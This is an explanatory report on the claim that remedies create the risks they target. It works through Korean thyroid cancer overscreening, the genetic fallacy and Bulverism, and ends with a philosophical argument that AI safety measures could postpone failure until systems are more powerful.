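# Do remedies create the risks they are meant to prevent? Causal, constructivist and motive versions of the claim

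## What are the three claims behind "the remedy creates the risk"?

"The remedy creates the risk" is a common reply to people who warn of a danger and propose a response. Critics have said it of cancer screening, security measures and, more recently, proposals for making artificial intelligence safe. The reply can mean three things: that the remedy does damage once people adopt it, that the risk exists only because experts described and measured it, or that the people promoting the remedy have a reason to exaggerate. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to prove one and conclude that another is true. In this report, a *hazard* is something in the world that can do harm, whether or not anyone has noticed or named it. A *remedy* is any measure that people propose or adopt against a hazard, such as a treatment, a law, a safety technique or a pause.

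A critic could make all three claims about thyroid cancer screening in South Korea and find support for each.

### The Korean screening boom

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover the thyroid, a hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck, but many clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014), a short article in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes what followed. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993, according to *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, an article in The ASCO Post for which H. Gilbert Welch gave an interview, and the death rate had not changed.

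Almost all the new cases were small papillary tumours, a slow-growing kind that many people have without knowing it. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026) notes that autopsies find one in about 10% of people, so scanning a large healthy population will reveal a great many.

In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) checked this explanation against the medical records of 5,796 patients, a national sample of people diagnosed in 1999, 2005 and 2008. New diagnoses per 100,000 people rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008, and tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the rise. Screening detected 15% of the tumours in 1999 and 56% in 2008. The median tumour size at diagnosis fell from 18 mm to 8 mm.

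Deaths from thyroid cancer hardly changed as diagnoses rose. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, counted 15,943 new cases and 322 deaths among Korean adults in 2006, and 44,174 new cases and 358 deaths in 2012, the peak year. Welch inferred, as MinnPost (2014) reported, that screening that saved lives would have lowered the death rate, or at least slowed its rise if the disease really was spreading, rather than leaving it flat.

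There is a way round this inference. Perhaps dangerous thyroid cancer did become far more common, and early surgery saved almost exactly as many extra people as would otherwise have died. That would be quite a coincidence, and it would have to repeat itself every year. The income figures that Kang and colleagues collected also fit it badly. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors seldom overdiagnose, poorer Koreans had more cases and more deaths. For thyroid cancer the cases followed the scans: in 2012 the richest fifth of adults, who had scans about twice as often as the poorest fifth, had 148 new cases per 100,000 against 85. (The poorest fifth still died of thyroid cancer slightly more often. That is weaker evidence, since a defender of screening could credit the scans for the difference.)

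"Flat" simplifies a little. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) found that the death rate had been falling slowly since 2002 in men and 2004 in women. By Welch's own reasoning, a fall could be a sign of lives saved, but this one was small. Kang and colleagues put the rate at 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–2010 and 0.8 in 2011–2015. Even if screening caused the entire fall, it would have prevented two deaths a year per million adults, in a period when about 950 per million were diagnosed each year.

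A more awkward finding is that thyroid cancer deaths per patient, as opposed to per head of population, rose after diagnoses dropped. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.76 deaths from thyroid cancer per 1,000 patient-years among people diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Some of this increase is expected, because when doctors stop counting harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average and the rate per patient rises even if nobody extra dies. But new diagnoses fell by slightly less than half, which would roughly double the rate, and it more than tripled. Short follow-up of the recent patients may explain part of the rest. Kim and colleagues leave open whether doctors now overlook some high-risk patients.

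Thyroid cancer kills 300 to 400 Koreans a year, but the Korean record undermines the belief that the tens of thousands of small tumours were a comparable danger. Doctors call the finding of a cancer that would never have hurt the patient *overdiagnosis*. Some researchers doubt that it explains the whole worldwide rise, since large tumours also became more common in the United States. Francis and colleagues simulated the American figures, allowing for a real increase in the disease. They estimated that 72% of papillary diagnoses between 1991 and 2019 were overdiagnosis even if every untreated early tumour had the survival odds of a cancer that had already spread, and 94% under their most favourable assumption.

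### Three versions of the claim

The *causal version* is the claim that a remedy, once people adopt it, causes harm or makes harm more likely. In Korea it is plainly true. Nearly everyone diagnosed with thyroid cancer had surgery, and roughly two-thirds had the extensive operation that leaves a patient on replacement hormones for life. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes the original article's complication figures, which come from the insurance claims of more than 15,000 surgical patients. Of these patients, 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a disorder of calcium control caused by damage to the small glands beside the thyroid, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Kang and colleagues counted 6,937 people in 2012 who needed care for either problem more than a month after their operation, about nineteen for every person who died of the cancer that year. MinnPost cites Welch's figure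 of two deaths from the surgery itself per 1,000 operations.

The *constructivist version* is the claim that experts' concepts, measurements and framing create a risk as a social object. A *social object* is something that exists because people recognise it and act on it, such as a diagnosis, a legal category or a security threat on an official list. For example, a woman with an undetected 8 mm tumour in her neck had no diagnosis, no surgeon and no reason to think of herself as ill. A $40 ultrasound scan made her a cancer patient, although it did not cause the tumour. Welch, in The ASCO Post's *Expect Questions From Patients*, describes screening at its most extreme as "turning the most people into patients".

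Experts can also undo the status. In 2016 an international group took one growth that had until then counted as a variety of papillary thyroid cancer and gave it a new name without the word "cancer" in it. Their grounds, which *Preoperative prediction of non-invasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features* summarises, were that none of 109 patients with such a growth had suffered a recurrence in 10 to 26 years, and that the word itself did harm. Nobody's neck changed that April. People with the growth stopped having cancer all the same. (Guidelines went on recommending removal of half the thyroid, to make sure that nothing more invasive was present, so the label went and some of the surgery stayed.)

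The *motive version* is the claim that those who offer the remedy gain by inflating the risk. Hyeong Sik Ahn, the lead author of the 2014 article, made a case for it a year later in his contribution to Beck, Birney and colleagues (2015), *Progress in Medicine*. Korean hospitals earned a fee for each service, marketed check-ups to healthy people, and over a decade expanded their screening facilities and hired more surgeons, until screening and cancer surgery had become an industry. Welch made a similar point to The ASCO Post, saying that the scan was cheap and the money came from the nodules and biopsies that followed. *Epidemiology of thyroid cancer in Asia in 2020 and its projection to 2040* adds that Korean health care relies heavily on out-of-pocket payment and private insurance, which creates many opportunities to sell unnecessary tests. The motive version doesn't require doctors to be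 dishonest, since they can sincerely believe in early detection and also earn from it.

In Korea, fees encouraged scans, scans turned people into patients, and those patients went to surgery. But each claim could have been true even if the other two were false.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. If salaried doctors with nothing to gain had operated on people who were already ill with a deadly tumour, some patients would still have lost their voices. The causal version would hold, though nobody would have invented a risk or profited from one. If publicly funded screening had produced as many diagnoses and doctors had then only monitored the tumours, as a few hospitals do, Korea would still have had tens of thousands of new cancer patients, but without the surgical injuries or the fees. Only the constructivist version would hold, unless the diagnosis frightened patients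 badly enough to harm them, in which case the label itself would have caused harm and the causal version would hold too. The motive version can also hold alone, because a clinic that charges for scans stands to profit from alarm even if its patients refuse every scan and its leaflets lead to no injuries or diagnoses.

The clinics' income therefore could not settle how dangerous the tumours were. If they had given the scans away, the same tumours would have turned up, the same few hundred people would have died each year, and Ahn, Kim and Welch could have written much the same article. If the clinics had earned just as much while deaths from thyroid cancer fell by two-thirds, the scans would look worthwhile. Stomach cancer screening in Korea provides a partial real comparison. Ahn notes that general practitioners sold endoscopies, which can detect stomach cancer, in the same offices. Jung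 and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, list the national stomach screening programme among the plausible reasons why that cancer has declined. The incentives for the two tests were similar, but the case for stomach screening looks a good deal better.

### Telling the versions apart

People rarely say which version they mean. "Screening created the Korean cancer epidemic" could be any of the three. One way to tell them apart is to ask what finding would make the claim false.

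| Version | What it is about | The claim in Korea | A finding that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Harm that follows from the remedy | Surgery injured people | Calcium and voice problems were no more common after surgery than among similar people who had none |
| Constructivist | The status of a category | Screening and diagnosis made people into cancer patients | Experts could redraw the definition of thyroid cancer without changing who counts as a patient |
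| Motive | The reliability of a speaker | Clinics gained from alarm about small tumours | Clinics earned as much from a clear scan as from a suspicious one |

Nothing in the last column concerns how deadly the tumours were. "The danger was overstated" is a separate claim, which would be false if people with small untreated tumours had gone on to die of them in large numbers. Often a single adjective introduces this claim. "Screening turned harmless growths into cancer patients" sounds purely constructivist, but "harmless" is a medical claim that needs its own evidence. The constructivist claim does not depend on it, because a person with a lethal tumour also becomes a cancer patient only on diagnosis.

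If a speaker can't name any finding that would change their mind, the test also shows that they have not yet made a claim that can be assessed.

### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures by how much: divide the first probability by the second. Take the claim that most of the newly found Korean tumours were harmless, and suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that a nearly flat death rate had a 90% chance of appearing if they were harmless and a 10% chance if they were dangerous:

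0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

Someone who started at even odds should now put the odds that the tumours were harmless at nine to one, a probability of 90%. The fact that clinics earned well from the boom is different, because clinics that charge for every scan and biopsy would earn well from a surge in diagnoses whether the tumours were harmless or deadly. If the chance is 95% either way, the ratio is 1, and someone who started at even odds should stay there. Inferring from the clinics' income that the tumours were harmless would be an instance of the genetic fallacy, and explaining why the doctors went wrong before showing that they had is what C. S. Lewis named Bulverism.

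*Rebutting* evidence supports the opposite conclusion, while *undercutting* evidence only removes support that other evidence seemed to give. The Korean case has both. A 15-fold rise in diagnoses looks at first like strong evidence that a dangerous disease is spreading. The news that clinics had begun scanning healthy people undercuts that evidence, because diagnoses would then have soared whether or not the disease had changed. This removes a reason to believe that the disease is spreading, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve it. The flat death rate rebuts the claim that a dangerous disease is spreading.

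The same applies to a single patient who thinks she needs an operation because her clinic told her so, and then learns how much the clinic earns from operations. She now has less reason to believe the clinic, but she has learned nothing about her tumour. If a second scan elsewhere shows it growing, the clinic's earnings don't weaken that evidence.

Critics and advocates now make all three claims about catastrophic risk from AI. The causal claim comes from some safety researchers, who worry that techniques for controlling AI systems also make them more useful and so speed up their development, and from opponents of a pause, who argue that it would hand the lead to less careful developers. Scholars who study how "existential risk" became a topic for governments often make the constructivist claim. The motive claim comes from rival developers, investors and some academics, who suspect that leading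 companies advertise the dangers of their own products to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A legislator who hears that "AI safety creates the risk" needs to know which claim she is hearing, because each calls for a different response. If a safety measure backfires, she should change the measure, but the hazard may be as large as ever. If the problem is how a category was defined, she can ask who defined it and what it includes. If the companies have a stake in the answer, she has a reason to look for evidence that is independent of them, as Korea's death records were independent of its clinics.

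## Is it always a mistake to judge a claim by its origin?

Logic textbooks often teach that it is, and call the mistake the *genetic fallacy*, from "genesis" rather than "genes". The fallacy is to infer that a claim is true or false from its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. That condition matters because some facts about a claim's origin are relevant, such as what a clinic earns from the operations it recommends.

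### How the fallacy got its name

Philosophers usually credit the name "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook, although Mortimer Adler had complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a book review eight years earlier. Cohen and Nagel used the name for a fairly narrow error. According to *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010), they described it as supposing that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace a logical analysis of its structure. For example, a history of how Greek geometers arrived at a theorem doesn't show whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

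In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew the distinction that textbooks now use to explain the genetic fallacy. He separated the *context of discovery*, how somebody came to hold an idea, from the *context of justification*, the evidence and argument that support it. A physicist might find a theorem by what Reichenbach called a "strange and obscure" route, then present it to colleagues in an orderly form that shows how the facts support it. Psychologists and historians study how the physicist found the theorem, and logicians assess the argument presented for it. Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating matters of discovery as if they were matters of justification.

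Reichenbach may have had a political reason for drawing the distinction. Ward cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that it amounted to denying that a scientist's being Jewish had anything to do with the validity of a hypothesis, and so ruled out any division between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. That motive is admirable, but by Reichenbach's own standard it doesn't show that the distinction is sound.

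The name has since spread to a family of mistakes. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes that some writers use it for any confusion of a thing's origin with its nature, as when someone objects to wedding rings because they once stood for ankle chains. Some textbooks condemn only attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, while others also condemn attempts to support one that way. One author defines the fallacy as discrediting only, but then explains that origins are irrelevant to an idea's viability, which would rule out using them as support too. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, collects more definitions and cites the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's verdict that the various uses have little in common beyond the name and a starting point in history.

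In some cases, though, judging a claim by its origin is clearly a mistake. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose her seat. It would be a mistake to infer that her position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her donations, voters might admire her courage, but it would be equally mistaken to infer that she was right.

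The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example with a real hazard and a real remedy. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered their own bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized the precedent. The history was accurate, but it had no bearing on how dangerous cigarettes are, because none of the overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful depends on trusting the Nazis.

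### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis described a related habit, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error. He wrote about it in the magazine *Time and Tide* in March 1941 and expanded the piece in 1944 under the title "Bulverism", after the habit's imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises from her reply that he need never refute anybody.

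Lewis was thinking of the followers of Freud and Marx. *Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) recounts his two examples. A Freudian responds to the claim that Elizabeth I was a great queen by saying that her admirers all have a mother-complex. A Marxist responds to the claim that economic freedom is a good thing by saying that the people who think so belong to a class that profits from it. Neither reply addresses Elizabeth's reign or the effects of free trade.

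To show what has gone wrong, Lewis supposes that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Someone else suspects wishful thinking. That person can find out what the balance is only by working through the sum, not by studying Lewis's psychology. Lewis's wishes are irrelevant if the arithmetic is correct, and may help explain why he did it so badly only if it is wrong. He concludes that one must show that a man is wrong before explaining why he is wrong.

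Bulverism and the genetic fallacy often occur together, but they are different errors. Suppose one friend reasons that because Lewis badly wants to be rich, his balance must be small. This is the genetic fallacy, because the wish doesn't support the conclusion. Now suppose another friend takes it for granted that Lewis is broke, and kindly remarks that people who are short of money often misread their accounts. This friend commits Bulverism by assuming, rather than inferring, that the balance is small and going on to explain why Lewis would get it wrong.

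The two errors need different repairs. The first friend could add a premise, for instance that people who long to be rich nearly always overstate their balance. That premise is probably false, but it would connect the wish to the conclusion. The second friend has no argument to repair. He needs a reason to think the balance is small, and until he has one, his psychological explanation is premature, even if it is correct and Lewis is in fact broke.

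Bulverism is also harder to notice because the assumption can be contained in a single word. Someone who asks "Why do doctors exaggerate the danger of small tumours?" is asking about doctors' psychology while assuming that they exaggerate. Critics of the Korean screening boom could fairly ask this because they had evidence from death records. Someone who asked it without such evidence would be committing Bulverism.

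Lewis objected to the habit partly because anyone can use it against anyone. In a line that a reader quotes in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he describes the Bulverist as trying to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons", while claiming the reverse for himself. Even people who agree with Lewis find the habit hard to avoid. Carson, in the middle of defending him, traces the views of Marx and Freud to their belief that ideas are natural events like any other, and then stops to answer the objection that he is now explaining why they believed what they did. (His answer is that he has to do this in order to reach their premises.)

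The same comment, however, quotes Lewis as holding that every belief has causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. In an example that Ward takes from the philosopher Larry Wright, a driver thinks her car needs servicing because it has begun to make a clunking noise. The noise caused her belief and is also a good reason for it.

### When an origin supports a belief

Klement sets out a series of argument schemes in which the origin of a belief bears on its truth. In the strongest, the fact itself helped cause the belief. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat, and the cat's being there helped cause that belief, then the belief is true. This argument is deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, but it is almost useless because anyone who could justifiably assert the premise already knows where the cat is.

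A more practical version appeals to how the belief was formed. If a person with good eyesight saw the cat in daylight from a few feet away, the belief is probably true, because seeing things under those conditions is reliable: it produces many more true beliefs than false ones. We can conclude this without independently knowing where the cat is. A variant relies on an intermediate fact. If a woman thinks it rained overnight because the street is wet, and wet streets usually mean rain, the origin of her belief also makes it likely to be true.

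All of these arguments require some knowledge of how the belief arose, and people often have to infer that too. Klement, writing in 2002, asks readers to suppose that he is convinced the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens but can't remember how he learned it. He knows that he doesn't form beliefs of this kind by guessing. The best explanation of his conviction is that he got it from a newspaper or a similar source, and such sources are usually right about where the Olympics will be, so he is probably right too.

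This pattern argues that a belief is true because its truth, or a reliable process, best explains why anyone holds it. Klement calls it *self-referential abduction*, "abduction" being the philosophers' term for reasoning to the best explanation. In one of his examples, people agree closely about the objects around them, and one might say that the best explanation is that the objects are there. In another, people in many places share certain moral intuitions, and a moral realist might say that they have all detected the same moral facts. Klement endorses neither argument, but he thinks their critics can discuss the origins of these beliefs without committing a fallacy. If the case for a moral belief is that only its truth could explain why people hold it, critics can fairly reply that upbringing would explain it equally well. The reply doesn't show that the belief is false, but it defeats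 that argument for it.

The same kind of argument applies to Ouija boards. People at a séance rest their hands on a cup, and it slides from letter to letter, spelling out words, without anyone being aware of steering it. Boudry's explanation is that everyone present is making tiny muscle movements without noticing, and together these push the cup. This explains the movement better than a spirit does. "You only believe in the spirit because your own hands are moving the cup" is therefore a good argument, even though it sounds like a textbook genetic fallacy, because the moving cup was the evidence for the spirit.

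### Why it is harder to discredit a belief

Each of Klement's supporting arguments has a negative counterpart, but the negative ones seldom apply. In one supporting argument, a cat on the mat causes the true belief that it is there. The counterpart needs a fact that causes someone to believe its opposite, and Klement's example requires an elaborate set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat look as if it is on top. The counterpart of a reliable process is an anti-reliable one, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. A claim that someone believes because of such a process is probably false.

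Most bad sources are far less bad than that. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Suppose a woman asks it whether the lump in her neck is dangerous, and it says yes. The ball had the same chance of saying yes whether the lump was dangerous or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she believes the ball, her belief has no support, but the lump is as likely to be dangerous as it was before she asked. Inferring that the lump must be harmless because her belief came from an eight-ball would treat the ball's answer as evidence.

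Klement says that eight-balls are right half the time. That is true over many questions, but it can mislead about a single answer. If the ball's answer is that a particular lottery ticket will win, it is almost certainly wrong, because tickets almost never win and the ball's answer doesn't change the odds.

An anti-reliable source is a much stranger thing. Imagine an adviser who answers four out of five yes-or-no questions wrongly, whichever answer happens to be correct. He says yes 20% of the time when the truth is yes, and 80% of the time when the truth is no:

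0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

If an adviser answered yes-or-no questions wrongly four times in five, a listener who started at even odds and heard him say yes should lower the probability to 20%. By believing the opposite of whatever he said, she would do as well as with an adviser who was right four times in five. But to be wrong that consistently, he would have to be sensitive to the truth in some way. Ignorance or wishful thinking wouldn't give him that sensitivity and would just make his answers less informative.

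Klement suggests two real examples. One is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything her parents believe, whose beliefs will be mostly false if her parents are mostly right. The other is a person who trusts an astrologer's very detailed predictions. These nearly always fail, but so does almost any detailed prediction. If the astrologer predicts that you will meet a dentist called Ruth on Thursday, the meeting is no less likely than it was before you read the prediction. So a source can be wrong more often than right without counting against a claim. It counts against the claim only if it is more likely to make the claim when the claim is false than when it is true.

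### What is left when the support goes

Ward tests this on a man with paranoid schizophrenia who says that someone is closely monitoring everything he does. A critic replies that the belief is false because the illness produced it. This doesn't follow, since people who care about the man may well be keeping an eye on him, and his illness makes that more likely. The critic could make the argument valid by adding that every claim the illness produces is false, but there is no reason to believe that. Even the weaker premise that most such claims are false would need evidence that the illness is anti-reliable, which Ward finds implausible.

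Boudry uses a similar case to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. If a friend tells you that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then find out that he has persecutory delusions, you stop taking the story seriously. Boudry thinks this is reasonable, and that if logicians call it a fallacy, their concept of a fallacy is flawed.

I think both are right about their cases, which differ in how likely each claim was to begin with. The CIA taps very few people's phones, so only the friend's word made his story worth considering. The diagnosis undercuts his testimony but isn't evidence against what he said, so the probability returns to where it started, close to zero. The reason to disbelieve him is that wiretaps are rare. In Ward's case the claim was more likely from the start, because families and doctors do watch over people who are seriously ill, so losing the man's testimony leaves the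 question open.

The friend's word was the only evidence, so removing it is enough to justify disbelief, without assuming that delusions are reliably false. We can therefore explain the example without Boudry's broader conclusion that no principled line separates the reasons for a belief from its causes. He also oversteps on religion. He argues that evolution left people too ready to detect an agent behind every rustle in the leaves, and that this explains why belief in gods is so compelling "despite its falsity". If the psychology is right, it weakens any argument that relies on people's intuitions about gods, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. That claim needs its own argument. Lewis's complaint was about people who assume a belief is false while explaining why others hold it, as Boudry does here.

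Ward defends arguments from origin, which he calls *genealogical critiques*. He concedes that they usually fail to prove a claim false, but says they can call into question a premise that someone has taken for granted. He imagines a man called Jason who argues that everything living in the ocean is a fish, that dolphins live in the ocean, and that dolphins are therefore fish. The argument is valid, but a listener who learns that Jason got his first premise from teachers who knew nothing about dolphins has good reason to check it, and will find that it is false. Jason also believes, because of a childhood head injury, that the cube root of 27 is 3, and a listener who checks this belief will find that it is true.

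Ward's practical example is medical research. When a drug company pays for a study that favours its own drug, he thinks it entirely appropriate to point out the funding. The funding doesn't entail that the results are wrong, but it gives readers a reason to examine the methods and data more closely. Ward insists that they do so case by case instead of writing off a whole field.

A critic who doubts a study because of its origin should explain how that origin could have produced the particular error she suspects. Without this requirement, she could cast suspicion on almost any study by finding something unflattering behind it. Funding is relevant because money can influence results, but nobody thinks the lead researcher's being left-handed is a reason to recheck the data. Even the funding should matter much less once readers have gone through the full data and found the analysis sound.

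The philosopher Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), distinguishes two ways in which the cause of a belief might count against it. A *blocking* debunker prevents the belief from ever being justified, whether or not the believer knows about it, as with the woman who trusts an eight-ball. An *undermining* debunker takes away the believer's justification only once she learns of it, as when someone reads an article in a respectable newspaper and later discovers that it was a paid advertisement.

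White doubts that learning what caused a belief gives you much reason to question it beyond what you could learn in other ways. Suppose you learn that you would have held the opposite political views if you had grown up in another town. This might prompt you to recheck your arguments, and it might make you more aware that people as intelligent as you disagree. Both are good reasons to be less sure. But you could have rechecked your arguments without hearing about your childhood, and you could have learned of the disagreement by visiting the other town.

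That doubt is serious for beliefs that people have their own arguments for, but it matters less in practice for beliefs they take from someone else. The newspaper reader's evidence was simply that a newspaper had reported the story, so finding out who wrote it is part of reassessing her evidence. One can agree with White that the causal information has no special power and still think she needs it.

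Judging a remedy by its origin is slightly different, because a ban or a screening programme is a practice, and practices aren't true or false. Queloz argues that the origin of a practice can give people a reason to keep it, if it arose as a sensible response to a need. The argument fails if the need has gone, a problem he calls *continuity failure*. A port that began quarantining ships because of plague had an excellent reason, but that reason doesn't justify the quarantine once there is no plague to keep out. The same applies to discreditable origins. The Nazis' reasons for restricting smoking are no evidence of whether a ban would prevent cancer today.

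### When the listener cannot do the sum

Lewis's rule works well for his own example because the sceptic can ask for the figures and add them up. It also works for Bulver's triangle because, as Carson says, anyone who doubts the father's claim can test it, which takes only a pencil and a few minutes. Most warnings about risk cannot be checked so easily.

Suppose Lewis's accountant reports a large balance, and a friend who can't read accounts is deciding whether to lend Lewis money. The rule that she must do the sum before asking about anyone's psychology would leave her with no way to proceed. But she can ask whether the accountant is qualified, whether he has made mistakes before, whether he gets a bigger fee if Lewis obtains the loan, and whether a second accountant with no stake in the matter would reach the same figure. These questions are about the claim's origin, but they aren't fallacious,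 because the accountant's word is her only evidence for the balance and the answers help her judge how reliable it is.

She would be wrong to conclude from the fee that Lewis was poor. The fee gives her a reason to disregard the accountant's figure or give it less weight, and then she has to rely on whatever else she knows about Lewis's finances. If she knows nothing else, she should say that she doesn't know and look for another accountant.

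Almost everyone has to rely on other people's conclusions about almost everything technical. A patient can't examine her own biopsy, and few legislators can check a toxicologist's model. Carson replies to worries about bias that it is the job of reason to remove distortions, whatever their source. That is good advice for the toxicologist, who can examine the model, but a legislator who can't check it has only the toxicologist's conclusion to reason about.

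The line between checking and trusting isn't sharp, though. The friend might be able to compare one month of the accounts with a bank statement. If she picks the month herself and the figures match, she has learned a little about the balance and rather more about the accountant. She can learn more from a few such checks than from a lot of speculation about his motives.

The origin of a belief can matter even when we can check the belief directly. Klement describes a mathematician who has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and doubts whether she has really proved it. She reassures herself by recalling that she rarely makes mistakes. If someone then points out that she worked in a hurry and under pressure to publish, she has less reason to be reassured, even though she has the proof in front of her. Boudry says that the origin of a mathematical belief doesn't matter as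 long as you have the proof. This is true enough of his example, that there is no largest prime number, because the proof takes a few lines and thousands of people have checked it. But if a proof is long and only its author has read it, how and when she wrote it still matters.

A claim's origin therefore matters to a listener to the extent that her reasons for believing the claim depend on it. If she has good independent evidence, she can ignore who first made the claim. If she is relying on someone's word, learning that the person is unreliable removes that support and leaves the claim as likely as her other evidence makes it. The origin is evidence against the claim only if the source is more likely to assert it when it is false than when it is true. She should also have some reason to think the speaker is mistaken before she tries to explain the mistake.

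Testing the causal version means looking at what happens to people after they adopt the remedy. If there are good records of injuries, it doesn't matter who invented the remedy or who is criticising it. But someone who has only a critic's word that the remedy does harm may reasonably ask how the critic knows and whether she has a rival remedy to sell.

The constructivist version is itself a claim about origins, so describing how experts created a category and decided who belongs in it is not a fallacy. The fallacy is to infer from this history that nothing in the category is dangerous.

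The motive version gives us a reason to trust the speaker's word less, just as the clinic's earnings gave its patient a reason to trust the clinic's word less. It is evidence against the danger itself only if speakers with such a motive are more likely to warn of a danger when there is none than when there is one.

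## If a remedy causes harm, what does that show about the original risk?

The harm a remedy causes usually shows nothing about the original risk. Suppose a patient has her appendix out and reacts badly to the anaesthetic. People with healthy appendixes have such reactions about as often as people with diseased ones, so her reaction is no evidence of whether she needed the operation.

Finding that a remedy causes harm lowers the estimate of the original hazard only when people have been counting that harm as part of the hazard. If a hospital records every death within a month of an operation as a death from the disease, and auditors then find that the surgery caused half of them, the disease killed only half as many of those patients as the hospital had recorded.

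Some claims that a remedy causes harm presuppose that the original hazard is real. Whether a claim does so depends on how the remedy is said to cause the harm.

### Amplifying, adding and exchanging hazards

A remedy *amplifies* the original hazard if it makes that hazard more likely or more severe, as when water thrown on burning oil spreads the fire. It *adds* a hazard if it introduces a separate one, such as a patient's reaction to an anaesthetic. It *exchanges* hazards if it replaces the suspected source of one with something that has its own dangers. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) cites a warning that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer and that scientists had studied them less.

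Only amplification requires the original hazard to be real. Water can spread a fire only if one is already burning. But an anaesthetic can injure a healthy patient, and farmers who replace a harmless pesticide with a toxic one are worse off even though the original alarm was false. The hazard that is amplified can still be small. A remedy that triples a one-in-a-million risk amplifies it, but only to three in a million.

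A critic who thinks that catastrophic AI is a fantasy can argue that safety rules waste money or entrench large companies, because those harms would be separate from the catastrophe. But they can't consistently also argue that safety research brings the catastrophe closer.

In *Risk vs. Risk*, the standard work on remedies that backfire, Graham and Wiener call the hazard a policy is aimed at the *target risk* and the hazards the policy introduces *countervailing risks*. They distinguish four types of countervailing risk, which Tumney's review of the book, *Risk versus risk*, lists as offset, transfer, substitution and transformation. The types depend on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. In an offset, the same people suffer the same kind of harm from a new source. In a transfer, different people suffer the same kind of harm. Early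 car airbags, for example, saved adults in crashes but killed some children. In a substitution, the same people suffer a different harm. Clozapine, one of the book's cases, treats schizophrenia but can dangerously lower the patient's white blood cell count. In a transformation, different people suffer a different harm.

These types help identify who gains and who loses from a policy. They don't show whether the target risk was real, so we still need to distinguish between amplifying, adding and exchanging hazards.

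### What a causal claim needs

The *perversity thesis* is the economist Albert Hirschman's name for the argument that an attempt to improve society will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he traced it through two centuries of opposition, first to the French Revolution, then to wider voting rights and the welfare state. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he objected that opponents used the argument so routinely that they could hardly have checked it each time.

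Whipple thought that regulators paid too little attention to remedies that backfire. But he wrote that nobody knew how common such cases were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without any conspicuous shift in risk.

Checking a causal claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the remedy. Before-and-after comparisons are often misleading because people tend to adopt remedies when a hazard is growing. Comparing places can mislead for a similar reason. Buildings attended by many fire engines suffer more damage than those attended by one, but only because fire services send more engines to bigger fires. A randomised trial avoids both problems because chance decides who gets the remedy.

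The comparison also has to cover total harm. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety equipment in American cars had led people to drive less carefully. If he was right, deaths from less careful driving offset some of the lives the equipment saved. Only a count of all deaths, including those of pedestrians, could show whether the equipment had done more harm than good.

Nobody can run this comparison for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. For AI, the evidence so far consists of philosophical arguments, mathematical models and small experiments.

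### The climber and the chalk

The best-developed argument that AI safety work amplifies the danger comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from eventually falling. If she falls now she may break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

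Their argument about AI has the same structure and four premises:

1. *Certain failure.* An AI system will at some point fail badly. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful the system is at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. *Comparison.* Safety measures raise the expected power of the system at that first failure, because they put the failure off while the system keeps growing.
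4. *Common decency.* One shouldn't do what one expects to make things worse.

It follows that one shouldn't provide the safety measures. The premises about damage require only that higher falls are worse on average. Some high falls might still do less damage than some low ones, for example if spikes and pillows were scattered under the cliff.

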